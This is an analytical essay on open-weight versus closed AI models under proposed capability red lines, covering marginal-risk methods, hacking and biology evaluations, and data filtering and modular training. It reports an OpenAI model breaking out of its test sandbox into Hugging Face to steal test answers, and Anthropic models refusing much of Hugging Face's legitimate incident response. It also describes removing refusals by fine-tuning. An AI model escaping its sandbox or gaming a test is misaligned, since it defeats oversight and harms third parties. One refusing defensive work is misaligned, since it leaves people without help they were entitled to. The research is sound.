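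An order that came in mid-June cannot be the main cause of that fall. Chinese models had taken more than 30% of OpenRouter's traffic every week since 8 February, up from an average of 11% in 2025, according to CNBC figures in The Decoder's *Chinese AI models regularly pass 30 percent on OpenRouter*. OpenRouter said these models were 60% to 90% cheaper than American rivals. Palazzolo's *Why Open-Source Models Are Benefitting From The White House Clampdown* gives rising costs as part of the explanation, along with developers who felt burned by relying on closed models.

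Spending data from Ramp, a corporate card provider, show no shift away from closed labs. In July the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose 1.1 percentage points to 43.5%, and OpenAI's rose slightly to 39.7% (Fortune, 2026). OpenRouter's users can switch models easily, so they probably react faster than most companies. The restrictions on Fable 5 also lasted less than three weeks, too short for many businesses to rebuild their software.

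### What concentration would cost

Objectors mainly claim that leaving the frontier to closed firms would raise prices, create dependence on a few suppliers, reduce outside scrutiny and give those firms too much political power.

The strongest evidence is on prices. AISI compared the cost of security tasks that both models in a pair solved every time. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. In another pair, the older Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These figures use advertised prices and cover only one kind of work, but they show that open models can do the same job for less money. Open models have not yet forced closed labs to cut prices, since CNBC found American prices per token still rising.

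A red line would leave the cheap models below it on the market, and most buyers don't need more than that now. Fable 5 accounted for only 6% of the tokens (units of text) that businesses bought from Anthropic, and 11.4% of what they spent there. Buyers would lose more if ordinary work came to need abilities beyond the line.

The June suspension also showed the risks of depending on a closed model. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that companies that had built Fable 5 into their products faced interruptions even if all their staff were American. Foreign governments had more reason to worry, because another such order could shut them out of the best American models altogether. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge expected them to look at Mistral, Cohere and Chinese open models. Customers still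 had closed alternatives. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for help with cybersecurity. Having several closed suppliers protects a buyer if one company fails, but it offers less protection against a government with authority over all of them.

The loss of outside scrutiny is harder to measure. AISI notes that some safety research, including some of its own, requires access to weights, and that closed providers can change or withdraw a model that others depend on. Closed labs let outsiders test their products. American and British officials and private groups spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before its release. But they had the company's cooperation, and probing a model from outside cannot replace studying its weights. Researchers already lack the weights of the strongest models, and a red line would also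 keep them from studying the nearly comparable open models that follow a few months later.

The evidence is thinnest on political power. The June episode confirmed that whoever controls a few firms controls who may use AI, but that power went to the government. Officials acted through a secret letter and then decided which customers could have GPT-5.6. Anthropic argued that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law by Congress. A clear capability rule might therefore restrain officials more than the improvised arrangement did. No comparable episode yet shows closed firms using a lead in AI to gain political power, the outcome that "digital feudalism" suggests.

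### Would open models last without a prohibition?

The worry that prohibitions would concentrate frontier AI depends on open developers continuing to publish strong models if governments let them. Lambert doubts that all of them can afford to. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he argues that the race depends largely on economic staying power. He expects Chinese open-weight labs to run into funding trouble first, possibly before the end of 2026, with the effect on their models appearing three to nine months later. He also thinks closed models are more robust than open ones with similar scores, which would make it harder for open developers to win the customers who pay most.

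Investors did not share that pessimism about Z.ai, whose shares rose more than 800% between their debut in January and mid-June. A high share price helps a company raise money, but it also gives shareholders a reason to ask why it gives its best product away.

Open developers can also change their minds, as Meta did twice in little more than a year. Z.ai, which had criticised frontier models that suddenly become unavailable, at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners because of its hacking ability. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, expects governments to reconsider too. He told AFP that if officials considered models as strong as Mythos risky, China would not want them open either.

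Someone who has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever its developer or a government decides. Fable 5's customers did not have that option in June. But no one is obliged to release a newer version, and at the pace of the past year, a copy that isn't updated falls about 12 points further behind the frontier each year.

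## How much danger does open release add?

The last step of the objection weighs the harm of concentration against the danger that a capability rule would prevent. That danger is the marginal risk, meaning what a release adds to the harm a criminal could already do with a search engine, ordinary hacking tools or a closed model. Defenders of open models argue that each release adds too little risk to justify a ban. Supporters of red lines reply that a test of marginal risk would let open release continue until the added danger is real.

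### A six-step method

The best-known method comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Most of the 25 authors were academics, but a few worked for organisations such as Meta and Hugging Face, which publish or host open models. They adapted a technique that computer security specialists use to analyse threats. Anyone assessing a particular kind of misuse should:

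1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
2. estimate how large the risk already is without open models;
3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older tools or with closed models;
5. judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition;
6. state the assumptions and what remains uncertain.

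Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies, on threats from phishing to biological weapons, against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that those six had failed to show that open models increased the danger, but did not conclude that the studies were wrong.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how to put numbers on the comparison. Analysts first estimate the risk of an attack without language models, using historical frequencies, incident reports and expert judgement, and then estimate it again with them. Say that criminals attempt some attack 100 times a year, that 2% of attempts succeed and that each success costs $50 million. The baseline is then $100 million a year. If a new model raises the number of attempts to 150 and the success rate to 3%, the total becomes $225 million, so the model has added $125 million.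 (The figures are invented.)

The method works less well for an AI system that escapes human control, because nobody has a historical rate for that. Red lines on self-replication or on systems that people cannot shut down therefore need another justification.

### Help with cyberattacks, as things stood in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues applied the steps to automated searches for software flaws. The threat came from lone hackers, small groups and states, all of which already had automated tools. An attacker needs only one flaw, while a defender has to deal with all of them. Defenders layered their protections, scanned their own software and paid outsiders to report bugs.

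On the fourth step, the researchers knew of no case in which malicious users had succeeded in automating the search with an open model. They also doubted that closed providers could reliably spot such misuse, because honest security testers make the same requests. On the fifth, they expected language models to help defenders, who have better access to their own systems. They concluded that the marginal risk was low, assuming that defenders would keep better tools than attackers and that stronger models would not change the balance between them.

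The same method gave the opposite result for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Open image models had already caused documented harm. People could adapt them to depict a particular person and run many of them on a phone or laptop. Step 5 offered little reassurance, because nobody could take such models out of circulation. So the method's result depends on the threat and is not biased in favour of openness.

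### What Washington concluded, and who agreed

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, considered whether to restrict open weights, monitor them or simply promote them. It recommended monitoring without restrictions, according to its fact sheet of 30 July 2024 (NTIA, 2024).

NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if it met three conditions. The risk had to be greater with open weights than with closed models, and greater with powerful general models than with small models or other technology, such as search engines. It also had to come from future releases and add to the risk from models already public. NTIA admitted that research on existing models could hardly establish this for models that did not exist yet, and that evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might arrive only after someone had released the dangerous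 model. Its report called it "too difficult" to conclude whether open models posed more marginal risks than benefits, in a passage that CSIS's *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate* quotes. The 2024 recommendation therefore reflected a lack of evidence more than a finding that open models were safe.

Most organisations that commented to NTIA liked the marginal-risk approach. Meta recommended it. GitHub, the code-sharing site, argued that the available evidence of marginal risk "does not substantiate government restrictions". Databricks, a data company, wanted open weights allowed "even at the frontier level". Outside the technology industry, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, which works on pandemics and biological weapons, also told the agency to consider marginal risk.

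Two years later, Z.ai and Concordia AI built the idea into their framework for open release. Tse and colleagues would scrutinise an open model according to how it compares with the closed frontier. Models well below the frontier would need only simplified tests, models level with it would need standardised tests, and models beyond it would need outside audits and continued monitoring after release. A model that crossed one of the framework's red lines, in biology for example, would not be released until its developers had reassessed it.

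These two uses of marginal risk can conflict. An open model might cross a biological red line a few months after a closed model did. On GitHub's reasoning, the closed model is part of the baseline, so the open one might add little risk and a ban would be unjustified. Under the framework, the release would stop, because the marginal comparison determines how closely to examine a model and does not excuse crossing a red line. NTIA leaned toward the stricter reading, warning that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open one.

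### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI ran the most thorough test of marginal risk by a developer. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company wanted to find out whether an adversary could train the model up to the level that OpenAI calls "High", at which a model could, for example, give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. It also wanted to find out whether the release would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology.

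*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers acted as an adversary trying to make an open-weight model dangerous. They assumed the adversary was a skilled team that could spend at least a million dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the model until it almost never refused requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking. They compared the results with three open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and with OpenAI's closed o3, which the company rated below its High capability level.

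The altered model scored one point above o3 on one of the four internal biology tests and below it on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek's model. The altered model clearly beat the other open models at troubleshooting real laboratory procedures. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

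The extra training barely helped with hacking. The model scored below o3 on every test, and neither model could get through any of the five simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or stopping too soon, which training on security problems did not fix.

The choice of comparisons skews the result in both directions. Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open models the same extra training as gpt-oss, so they probably understated what people could already do with those models, which makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. But in biology they compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that does not refuse, as a stand-in for what an adversary might get by breaking the safeguards. Ordinary customers could not use that version, so gpt-oss looks less dangerous than it would next to the o3 they could use.

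Petropoulos and colleagues criticise the whole approach for resting on "a moving target" that is judged by internal rules without outside oversight. They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability within weeks, without publishing comparable tests.

### The evaluation of Kimi K3

Two government testers, AISI and CAISI, made a similar comparison in July 2026, when they examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the days before its weights were due out. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July. In one test, models tried to build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web-page code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, and GLM-5.2, the best open model a month earlier, scored 24%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, taking over the target, while the strongest closed models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

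The testers also used the 32-step simulated company network on which AISI had tested GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Four closed models had done so before, the best in six or seven attempts out of ten. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directed it and gave it a way in. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result does not apply to well-defended companies.

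How much danger Kimi K3 adds depends on what it is compared with:

| Baseline | Kimi K3's result | Added ability |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest US closed models, safeguards off | 17 steps of the network attack on average, against 28.5 | None |
| GLM-5.2, an open model | 17 steps, against 11 | Considerable |
| US closed models as the public gets them | Not tested | Unknown |

The untested comparison is the most relevant one for a criminal without special access, who would face a closed model's filters. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A closed model may be far more capable but less useful to that criminal if its filters hold.

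A model's capability alone is not enough to predict how many attacks will follow. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) points out that a skilled team with vast computing power was running Anthropic's Mythos when it found its celebrated software flaws. He asks whether there are attackers who have the skill, computers and motive, and are held back only by the weakness of today's open models. That is the first of the six steps, and he doubts that anyone knows the answer.

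Some supporters of open models are less confident than they were. In late October, after a wave of disclosures of critical software flaws that people called "Black October", Lambert published a post titled *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*. He described Black October as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, though he took the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system was working. A disclosure means that someone found a flaw and reported it, which is what defenders want. A surge in disclosures doesn't prove that attackers have gained more than defenders, or that open models are responsible. Casper and colleagues still consider it unclear how much risk open models add compared with closed ones.

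### A baseline that keeps rising

Each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. If a regulator approves any model that adds no more than 10% to the existing risk, ten such models in a row could multiply the risk by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, without giving the regulator a reason to stop any of them. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI urged developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, so that a series of releases does not push open models to a dangerous level without any clear jump. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the same concern and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

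In hacking, the gains from one open-weight model to the next have been fairly large. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps of the simulated attack in June 2026, and Kimi K3 averaged 17 a month later. Anyone who compared Kimi K3 only with the best closed models would have called its marginal risk negligible, and would approve the next open-weight model on the same grounds as long as closed models stayed ahead.

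Defenders of open release argue, with good reason, that if an equally capable model is already available to download, stopping one more developer achieves very little and deprives users of a better or cheaper product. That is true for a single company or country, but it is less persuasive against an international red line, which would stop every developer in the participating countries at once. Negotiators would need to compare a world in which nobody publishes such models with one in which everyone may. They could still take into account models that people have already downloaded, since no treaty can recall them. A red line set below the capabilities of those models would give up the benefits of open release for almost no safety.

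### Safeguards that fail, and releases that last

The better the safeguards on closed models work, the more danger open release adds. Those safeguards are neither perfect nor useless, and how well they work probably varies by threat. Semafor relayed a *New York Times* report in August 2026 that Boko Haram militants in Nigeria were planning attacks with AI, mostly with closed models. That undermines the claim that closed models keep AI out of the wrong hands, although planning a raid takes much less specialised help than making a pathogen.

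The permanence of an open release is harder to include in a calculation. Analysts estimate marginal risk on a particular day, but the weights stay in circulation long after the estimate is out of date. Tse and colleagues note that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can never take them back. Waiting is therefore valuable because it keeps both choices available while people learn more. Estimating that value would require the chance that someone later finds a dangerous use for the model, the time defenders would need to respond, and the losses to everyone who goes without the model in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out unknown risks. It also gives no way to weigh benefits against risks, and it doesn't count what society loses when a developer doesn't release a model. So an estimate of marginal risk, whether low or high, isn't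 enough by itself to decide whether to release a model.

Scott Alexander, a blogger sympathetic to concerns about AI safety, would rather wait for evidence than try to estimate unknown risks. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he predicts that criminals will use open models for hacking, that the damage may run to billions of dollars, and that governments will then clamp down, long before society collapses. He thinks campaigning for a ban before then would waste political capital. He is less worried about open models seizing power from humans, arguing that closed models, if aligned with what people want, will have a lead of about six months in which to warn people and prepare for the danger.

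Alexander's plan depends on the first disaster being small. A ban passed afterwards would stop later models, but criminals would still have the one that caused the harm. This may be tolerable for hacking, because an old model becomes somewhat less dangerous as defenders fix flaws. AISI makes the related point that the lag between closed and open models gives defenders with access to the best closed models time to prepare. The benefit depends on those defenders finding flaws within four to seven months and on everyone else installing the fixes.

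### When Hugging Face needed an open model

In July 2026, Hugging Face couldn't get enough help from closed models against an attack on its systems. OpenAI had been testing its models' hacking ability when, according to Willison, a model broke out of its isolated test environment and into Hugging Face's systems to steal the answers to the test. OpenAI attributed the attack to a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

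Hugging Face's staff first tried to investigate the attack with Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, according to Fortune (2026). The models refused much of the work because of their safety rules. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, where it reconstructed about 17,600 logged events. Running the model locally kept the logs, which contained stolen credentials, inside the company. The staff found that the attacker had gained administrator control over parts of the internal systems and could have changed private source code. They found no sign that the attacker had altered public models or datasets, DeepLearning.AI reports in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

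The episode is good evidence that open models help defenders. Closed providers' filters could not distinguish people responding to an attack from people carrying one out, and restricting open release would not have stopped the attack, because the attacking models were closed. The episode also contradicts the assumption behind the reassuring 2024 estimate, because for several days the attacker had better tools than the defenders.

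Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 is weaker evidence against a red line, because the company did not need an open model at the frontier. GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier, and a line set above its level would have left it available. A developer also cannot easily offer such help only to defenders. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allow it to help develop software attacks, so criminals can get the same help Hugging Face did. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* notes that Hugging Face was both the victim and a major distributor of models with no safety layer.

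Closed labs can also partly fix the problem. OpenAI afterwards added Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders fuller access. This helps organisations that the lab trusts and that enrol before an attack. It would do less for a small hospital or a foreign ministry during an emergency, when either could download an open model the same day.

### Why biology may be different

In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders use the same skill to find flaws, and a fix can spread to millions of machines within days. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions that Google's AI agent Big Sleep reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw in 2025. It also warns that tools for finding flaws may help attackers just as much.

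Amodei thinks biology lacks even that rough symmetry between attack and defence, because an attack might be quick to prepare while defence takes years. In his July post for Anthropic, he gave Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use, as the best case for defenders. An open model could help vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, but the researchers would still have to run trials, build factories and reach billions of people. The 2026 safety report cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it.

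A model's help may not lead to attacks on that scale. Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding the information needed for a biological attack. They also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle. Alexander notes that the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism killed no one. He expects AI to make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would serve as a warning. But he concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so nobody might attempt an attack between those two points.

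Some defences against biological attacks work whichever model an attacker uses. Companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, and health agencies can watch for unusual outbreaks. Strengthening these defences would lower the marginal risk of every open model at once, which makes it attractive to both sides. The 2026 safety report finds little evidence so far on how well these defences work against AI-assisted attacks.

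The 2024 studies are also too old to settle what today's models can do. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its closed product ChatGPT Agent as having High biological capability, and open models have since caught up with closed models of that age on general benchmarks. The Kimi K3 assessment covered only hacking. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do, but that doesn't show how much its answers would help. A government could learn far more by repeating OpenAI's worst-case biology test on the strongest open models of 2026 and giving the rival models the same extra training that OpenAI gave only its own.

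## Can safeguards survive the release of weights?

To meet the 10% limit in the invented example, an open-weight developer would have to publish a model that lacks the dangerous ability, or one whose dangerous ability outsiders would find too costly to restore. If developers could do this reliably, a capability rule would burden open and closed models much more equally, and the third step of the objection would lose most of its force.

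### Safeguards added after training

A developer first trains a model to predict enormous amounts of text, a stage called pretraining. According to research that Casper and colleagues cite, models acquire most of their core knowledge at this stage. The developer teaches the model to refuse certain requests only afterwards, so the knowledge remains when others train the model to stop refusing.

Some researchers have tried "unlearning", which adjusts a trained model so that it loses its knowledge of a particular subject. It tends to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which state-of-the-art unlearning failed after further training on as few as ten unrelated examples. Tests can also make a safeguard look more durable than it is. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to fix this by running the same tampering attacks on 21 open-weight models, five of them specially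 hardened, and checking whether models that still refuse requests are also still useful.

Other proposals would encrypt a model so that it runs only with an authorised key. Nobody has demonstrated this on a frontier model, and a model that needs its developer's permission to run would lack the openness that defenders of open weights value.

### Leaving the knowledge out

The most durable method so far is to stop the model from learning the dangerous subject in the first place. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on biology related to weapons. They worked in three steps:

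1. They drew up a list of telling terms from about 24,000 documents on sensitive biology, and flagged any training document that contained at least two of them.
2. In one version they discarded everything flagged. In a milder one, a small classifier reviewed the flagged documents from the last phase of training and let the harmless ones back in.
3. They trained models from scratch on what was left, and an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data for comparison.

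Each model had 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens of text. The strict version of the filter discarded 8.4% of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4% in the last one. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The researchers tested the models on a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology related to weapons, rather than asking how to build weapons. The set was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a format in which a model cannot compare the options. In that format the filtered models did no better than chance, and filtering did not reduce their general abilities.

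The team then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training (a step is one small update to the weights) on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after the original training could withstand. Further training on harmless text, Wikipedia articles, did not bring the knowledge back either, although it quickly undid the safeguards added after the original training.

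Filtering did much less when the missing information was in the prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models the relevant summary with each question. The filtered models answered well because they could still read and reason. A safeguard added after training helped here, so the two methods complement each other. However, no combination withstood every attack.

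O'Brien and colleagues point out that a model adds little to a document people can easily find and read themselves. This is reassuring when one document contains the whole answer, but less so when a strong model can search the web by itself, combine many sources and help work out why an experiment failed.

### What it costs to undo

Training on three hundred million tokens takes little computing. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that reversing the *Deep Ignorance* safeguard would cost less than $100 for someone who already had suitable data and the skill to use it.

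The main obstacle to restoring filtered knowledge may be getting the data. The biology questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost more than $200,000 to make, and those were a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which would be harder to assemble. So filtering probably stops an amateur and delays a small group, but it would hardly slow a state weapons programme, which has its own experts and documents.

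Filtering training data is a weak safeguard when the removed data is public. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of up to 3 billion parameters to predict protein sequences, leaving out proteins from viruses. The models became worse at viral proteins and stayed about as good at others. Further training on the missing sequences restored most of the lost performance for at most $80. The cost rose steeply with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. They suggest also controlling access to the data, because their models did not readily generalize from other viral families to an excluded one.

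Even without retraining, a filtered biological model may contain information its developer meant to exclude. The developers of Evo 2, an open model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. But *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that Evo 2's internal workings contained enough information to predict some properties of viruses about as well as a model trained without filtering.

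OpenAI has come closest to testing data filtering on a large commercial language model. It reduced the share of biology data in training gpt-oss, but not in training o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals from both and expected o4-mini to be better at biology. But gpt-oss did about as well as its general ability would predict, and they concluded that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". Because OpenAI had only reduced the biology data, the result is weak evidence about strict filtering. It does show that a developer cannot claim that filtering worked without testing the finished model.

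### Making the ignorance last

Newer methods of filtering training data remove more of the targeted knowledge and less of everything else. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to keep biology intact. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power, compared with about one-thirtieth for document filtering. Performance on biology fell slightly.

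They also tested whether filtering might leave a model too ignorant of a subject to know when to refuse. After the same refusal training, their word-filtered model refused medical questions about twice as often as an ordinary model, but refused other questions no more often. Models seem to recognise unfamiliar subjects fairly easily.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) filtered medical documents out of the training data, then used some of them as negative examples, pushing the model away from them at regular intervals throughout pretraining. It measured how much medical text each model needed to predict as well as an unfiltered one.

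| Method, in models of about 1 billion parameters | Medical text needed to catch up (million tokens) | Harm to biology (rise in prediction error) |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | 0.10 | 0.44 |
| Filtering words and phrases | 0.23 | 1.01 |
| Filtering documents, then unlearning | 0.15 | 1.13 |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 | 0.59 |

Suppression made the model about 20 times as hard to retrain as filtering alone, and the advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model read in pretraining. That figure isn't comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether it could answer questions. Neither result shows how these methods would work in a frontier model. Z.ai has published a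 model with a trillion parameters, roughly 145 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*.

### A removable part of the model

Filtering has a commercial drawback: it takes the knowledge away from everyone, including vaccine researchers, and a developer who wants a second version with the knowledge has to train another model. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present a way to avoid this in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of them work at AE Studio, a research company that collaborated with Anthropic on the project.

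One method adds a small extra module to each layer of the model for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on ordinary text, its general-purpose part learns as usual. On a virology text, the general part and the virology module predict the next word together. The module always learns from the result, but the general part learns from it only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Knowledge of virology therefore collects mostly in the module, and deleting the module removes most of it. A developer could delete the sensitive modules before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted customers.

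Roland and colleagues score a model by the fraction of training that an ordinary model needs to perform equally well. A model that matches an ordinary one stopped 60% of the way through training scores 0.6. In a first test on children's stories, the modular model scored 0.95 on topics it was meant to keep, against 0.96 for separately filtered models. On one topic it was meant to forget, it scored 0.61 and the filtered model scored 0.65. Neither score falls to zero, because knowing how stories work helps with any topic.

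They then trained models of 800 million parameters on web pages, code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialised programming language. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and took one training run instead of five. When half the training data lacked subject labels, which is closer to real data, deletion worked much better than filtering. The removed subjects scored 0.60, against 0.85 with filtering.

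The method's results also stayed close to those of filtering in models of up to 5 billion parameters, and the performance gap between kept and forgotten subjects widened with size. But larger models are still better in absolute terms at the subjects they are supposed to have forgotten, according to Roland and colleagues' blog post about the work. The durability test was also mild, since the simulated attacker had about half a million tokens of text, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount in *Deep Ignorance*.

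In his July post for Anthropic, Amodei mentioned modular training as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. Nobody has yet worked out how to turn such a model into a chatbot without disturbing the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not applied the method to any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

### Skills that resist separation

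Facts about a particular virus appear in a small share of documents, so a developer can find and remove them. Hacking skill is harder to remove this way because a model learns it largely from ordinary code. Roland and colleagues trained one of their modules on cybersecurity research papers, and success meant that the model became worse at predicting such papers. That does not show it would become worse at breaking into computers. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss, in which general weaknesses caused most of the hacking failures, suggests it might not. Anthropic concedes that some abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

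Self-replication raises the same difficulty. A system that copies itself to another computer needs to manage files, accounts and servers, which is what customers pay AI agents to do.

Whether a model deceives its developers or resists shutdown depends more on its tendencies than on what it knows. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge but fails for tendencies. They cite studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into misbehaving, perhaps because a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to avoid it. This is a hypothesis, and most of the evidence concerns toxicity rather than loss of control. Still, neither filtering nor modular training has been shown to keep a published model from deceiving people.

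### Which red lines could an open developer meet today?

The case that safeguards can survive release is strongest for biological weapons. A developer could filter its training data strictly, test the model with refusals removed, and publish a model with little more knowledge of pathogens than a general reader has. If a prohibition covered what the model can do as released, or after modest retraining, the developer could probably comply, at least with a small model. But Tse and colleagues recommend testing what a well-resourced outsider could do with the weights, and no published result shows that a frontier open-weight model would pass that test. The same methods might work for chemical and nuclear weapons, though researchers have tested them less in those areas.

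For cyberattacks, an open developer has no comparable option. It can comply only by releasing a model that is weaker at programming in general or by waiting until defenders have caught up, so almost all of the unequal effect remains.

Nobody has a proven technical fix for self-replication or deception, and closed developers could not demonstrate compliance either. A shutdown requirement would be harder for open developers to meet, as the dispute over the first draft of SB 1047 showed.

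More money could change some of this. Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss durable safeguards, and want companies that publish weights to invest in them as seriously as in releases. But the progress so far is in biology, while hacking prompted both the June order against Fable 5 and the White House's review of closed models.

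## Can a red line be drafted to treat open and closed models alike?

Amodei's answer to the objection was to require the same tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. A rule with neutral wording can still affect open and closed models differently. In the 10% example, the same limit let a company sell access to its model but stopped it from publishing the model's weights.

"Neutral effect" can mean that the same *model* gets the same verdict however its developer offers it, or that the same *danger to the public* gets the same verdict. The company's closed service helps with 1% of forbidden requests, and the published weights help with 60%. Under the first meaning, a rule must allow both or forbid both, while under the second it must allow the service and forbid the release.

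Let *c* be the share of forbidden requests that a model helps with when its safeguards are off, and *r* the share that the closed service helps with. No rule can satisfy both kinds of neutrality when the legal limit falls between *r* and *c*. The conflict goes away only if *r* rises to meet *c* because the closed service's safeguards don't work, or if *c* falls below the limit because the developer left the dangerous knowledge out of the model. Objectors usually mean the first kind of neutrality and supporters of capability rules the second, so each side can call its preferred rule neutral.

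### Five clauses and one model

A negotiator could choose among at least five kinds of clause. The wordings below are invented, and the model is the one from the 10% example.

| Clause | Possible wording | Closed service | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit with safeguards off | Nobody may offer the public a model that, with its safeguards off, helps with more than 10% of forbidden requests | Fails (60%) | Fails (60%) |
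| Limit on residual risk | Nobody may offer the public a model that helps with more than 10% of forbidden requests in the form the public can obtain | Passes (1%) | Fails (60%) |
| Duty to test | Developers must have independent experts test a model, and publish the results, before any release | Passes | Passes |
| Use prohibition | Nobody may use AI to help make a weapon of mass destruction | Passes, though a user may break the law | Passes, though a user may break the law |
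| Exemption for open models | The limit on residual risk does not apply to open-weight models | Passes (1%) | Passes (exempt) |

The safeguards-off limit is the only one of the five that forbids this model in both forms. It is also the hardest on closed labs, because it would stop a company from selling a service that almost never gives dangerous help. Vaccine researchers who could have used that service safely would lose access to it.

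Under a residual-risk limit, a closed lab can comply by putting a filter in front of its model, while an open developer has to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model itself. Under a safeguards-off limit, both have to remove it, which would give closed labs a commercial reason to develop data filtering and removable modules. A thief who stole their weights would also get a less dangerous model. In biology, that might be worthwhile. In hacking, nobody knows how to remove the skill without making a model worse at programming, so a strict safeguards-off limit could stop both kinds of developer from offering better coding models.

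"Safeguards off" also needs a definition. A regulator could mean a model that no longer refuses, or one that a skilled team has spent a million dollars retraining, as OpenAI's researchers assumed in their worst-case test of gpt-oss. More models will fail if the assumed budget is larger. Regulators can remove an open model's safeguards and test it themselves, but to test a closed model this way they need the company to provide an unprotected version. American and British government testers have compared Kimi K3 with closed models whose safeguards were off, so such tests are possible when companies cooperate.

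A limit on residual risk favours closed labs, and better testing would narrow their advantage but not remove it. The closed service would still meet the limit unless more than about 15% of forbidden requests came from people who had got past its safeguards.

A duty to test permits both open and closed release, at least on paper. Open developers have more to test under it, because they must check what the model could do after outsiders modify it as well as what it does at release. A closed lab can publish a bad result, add a filter and test again, but an open developer that publishes one along with the weights shows attackers which model to download.

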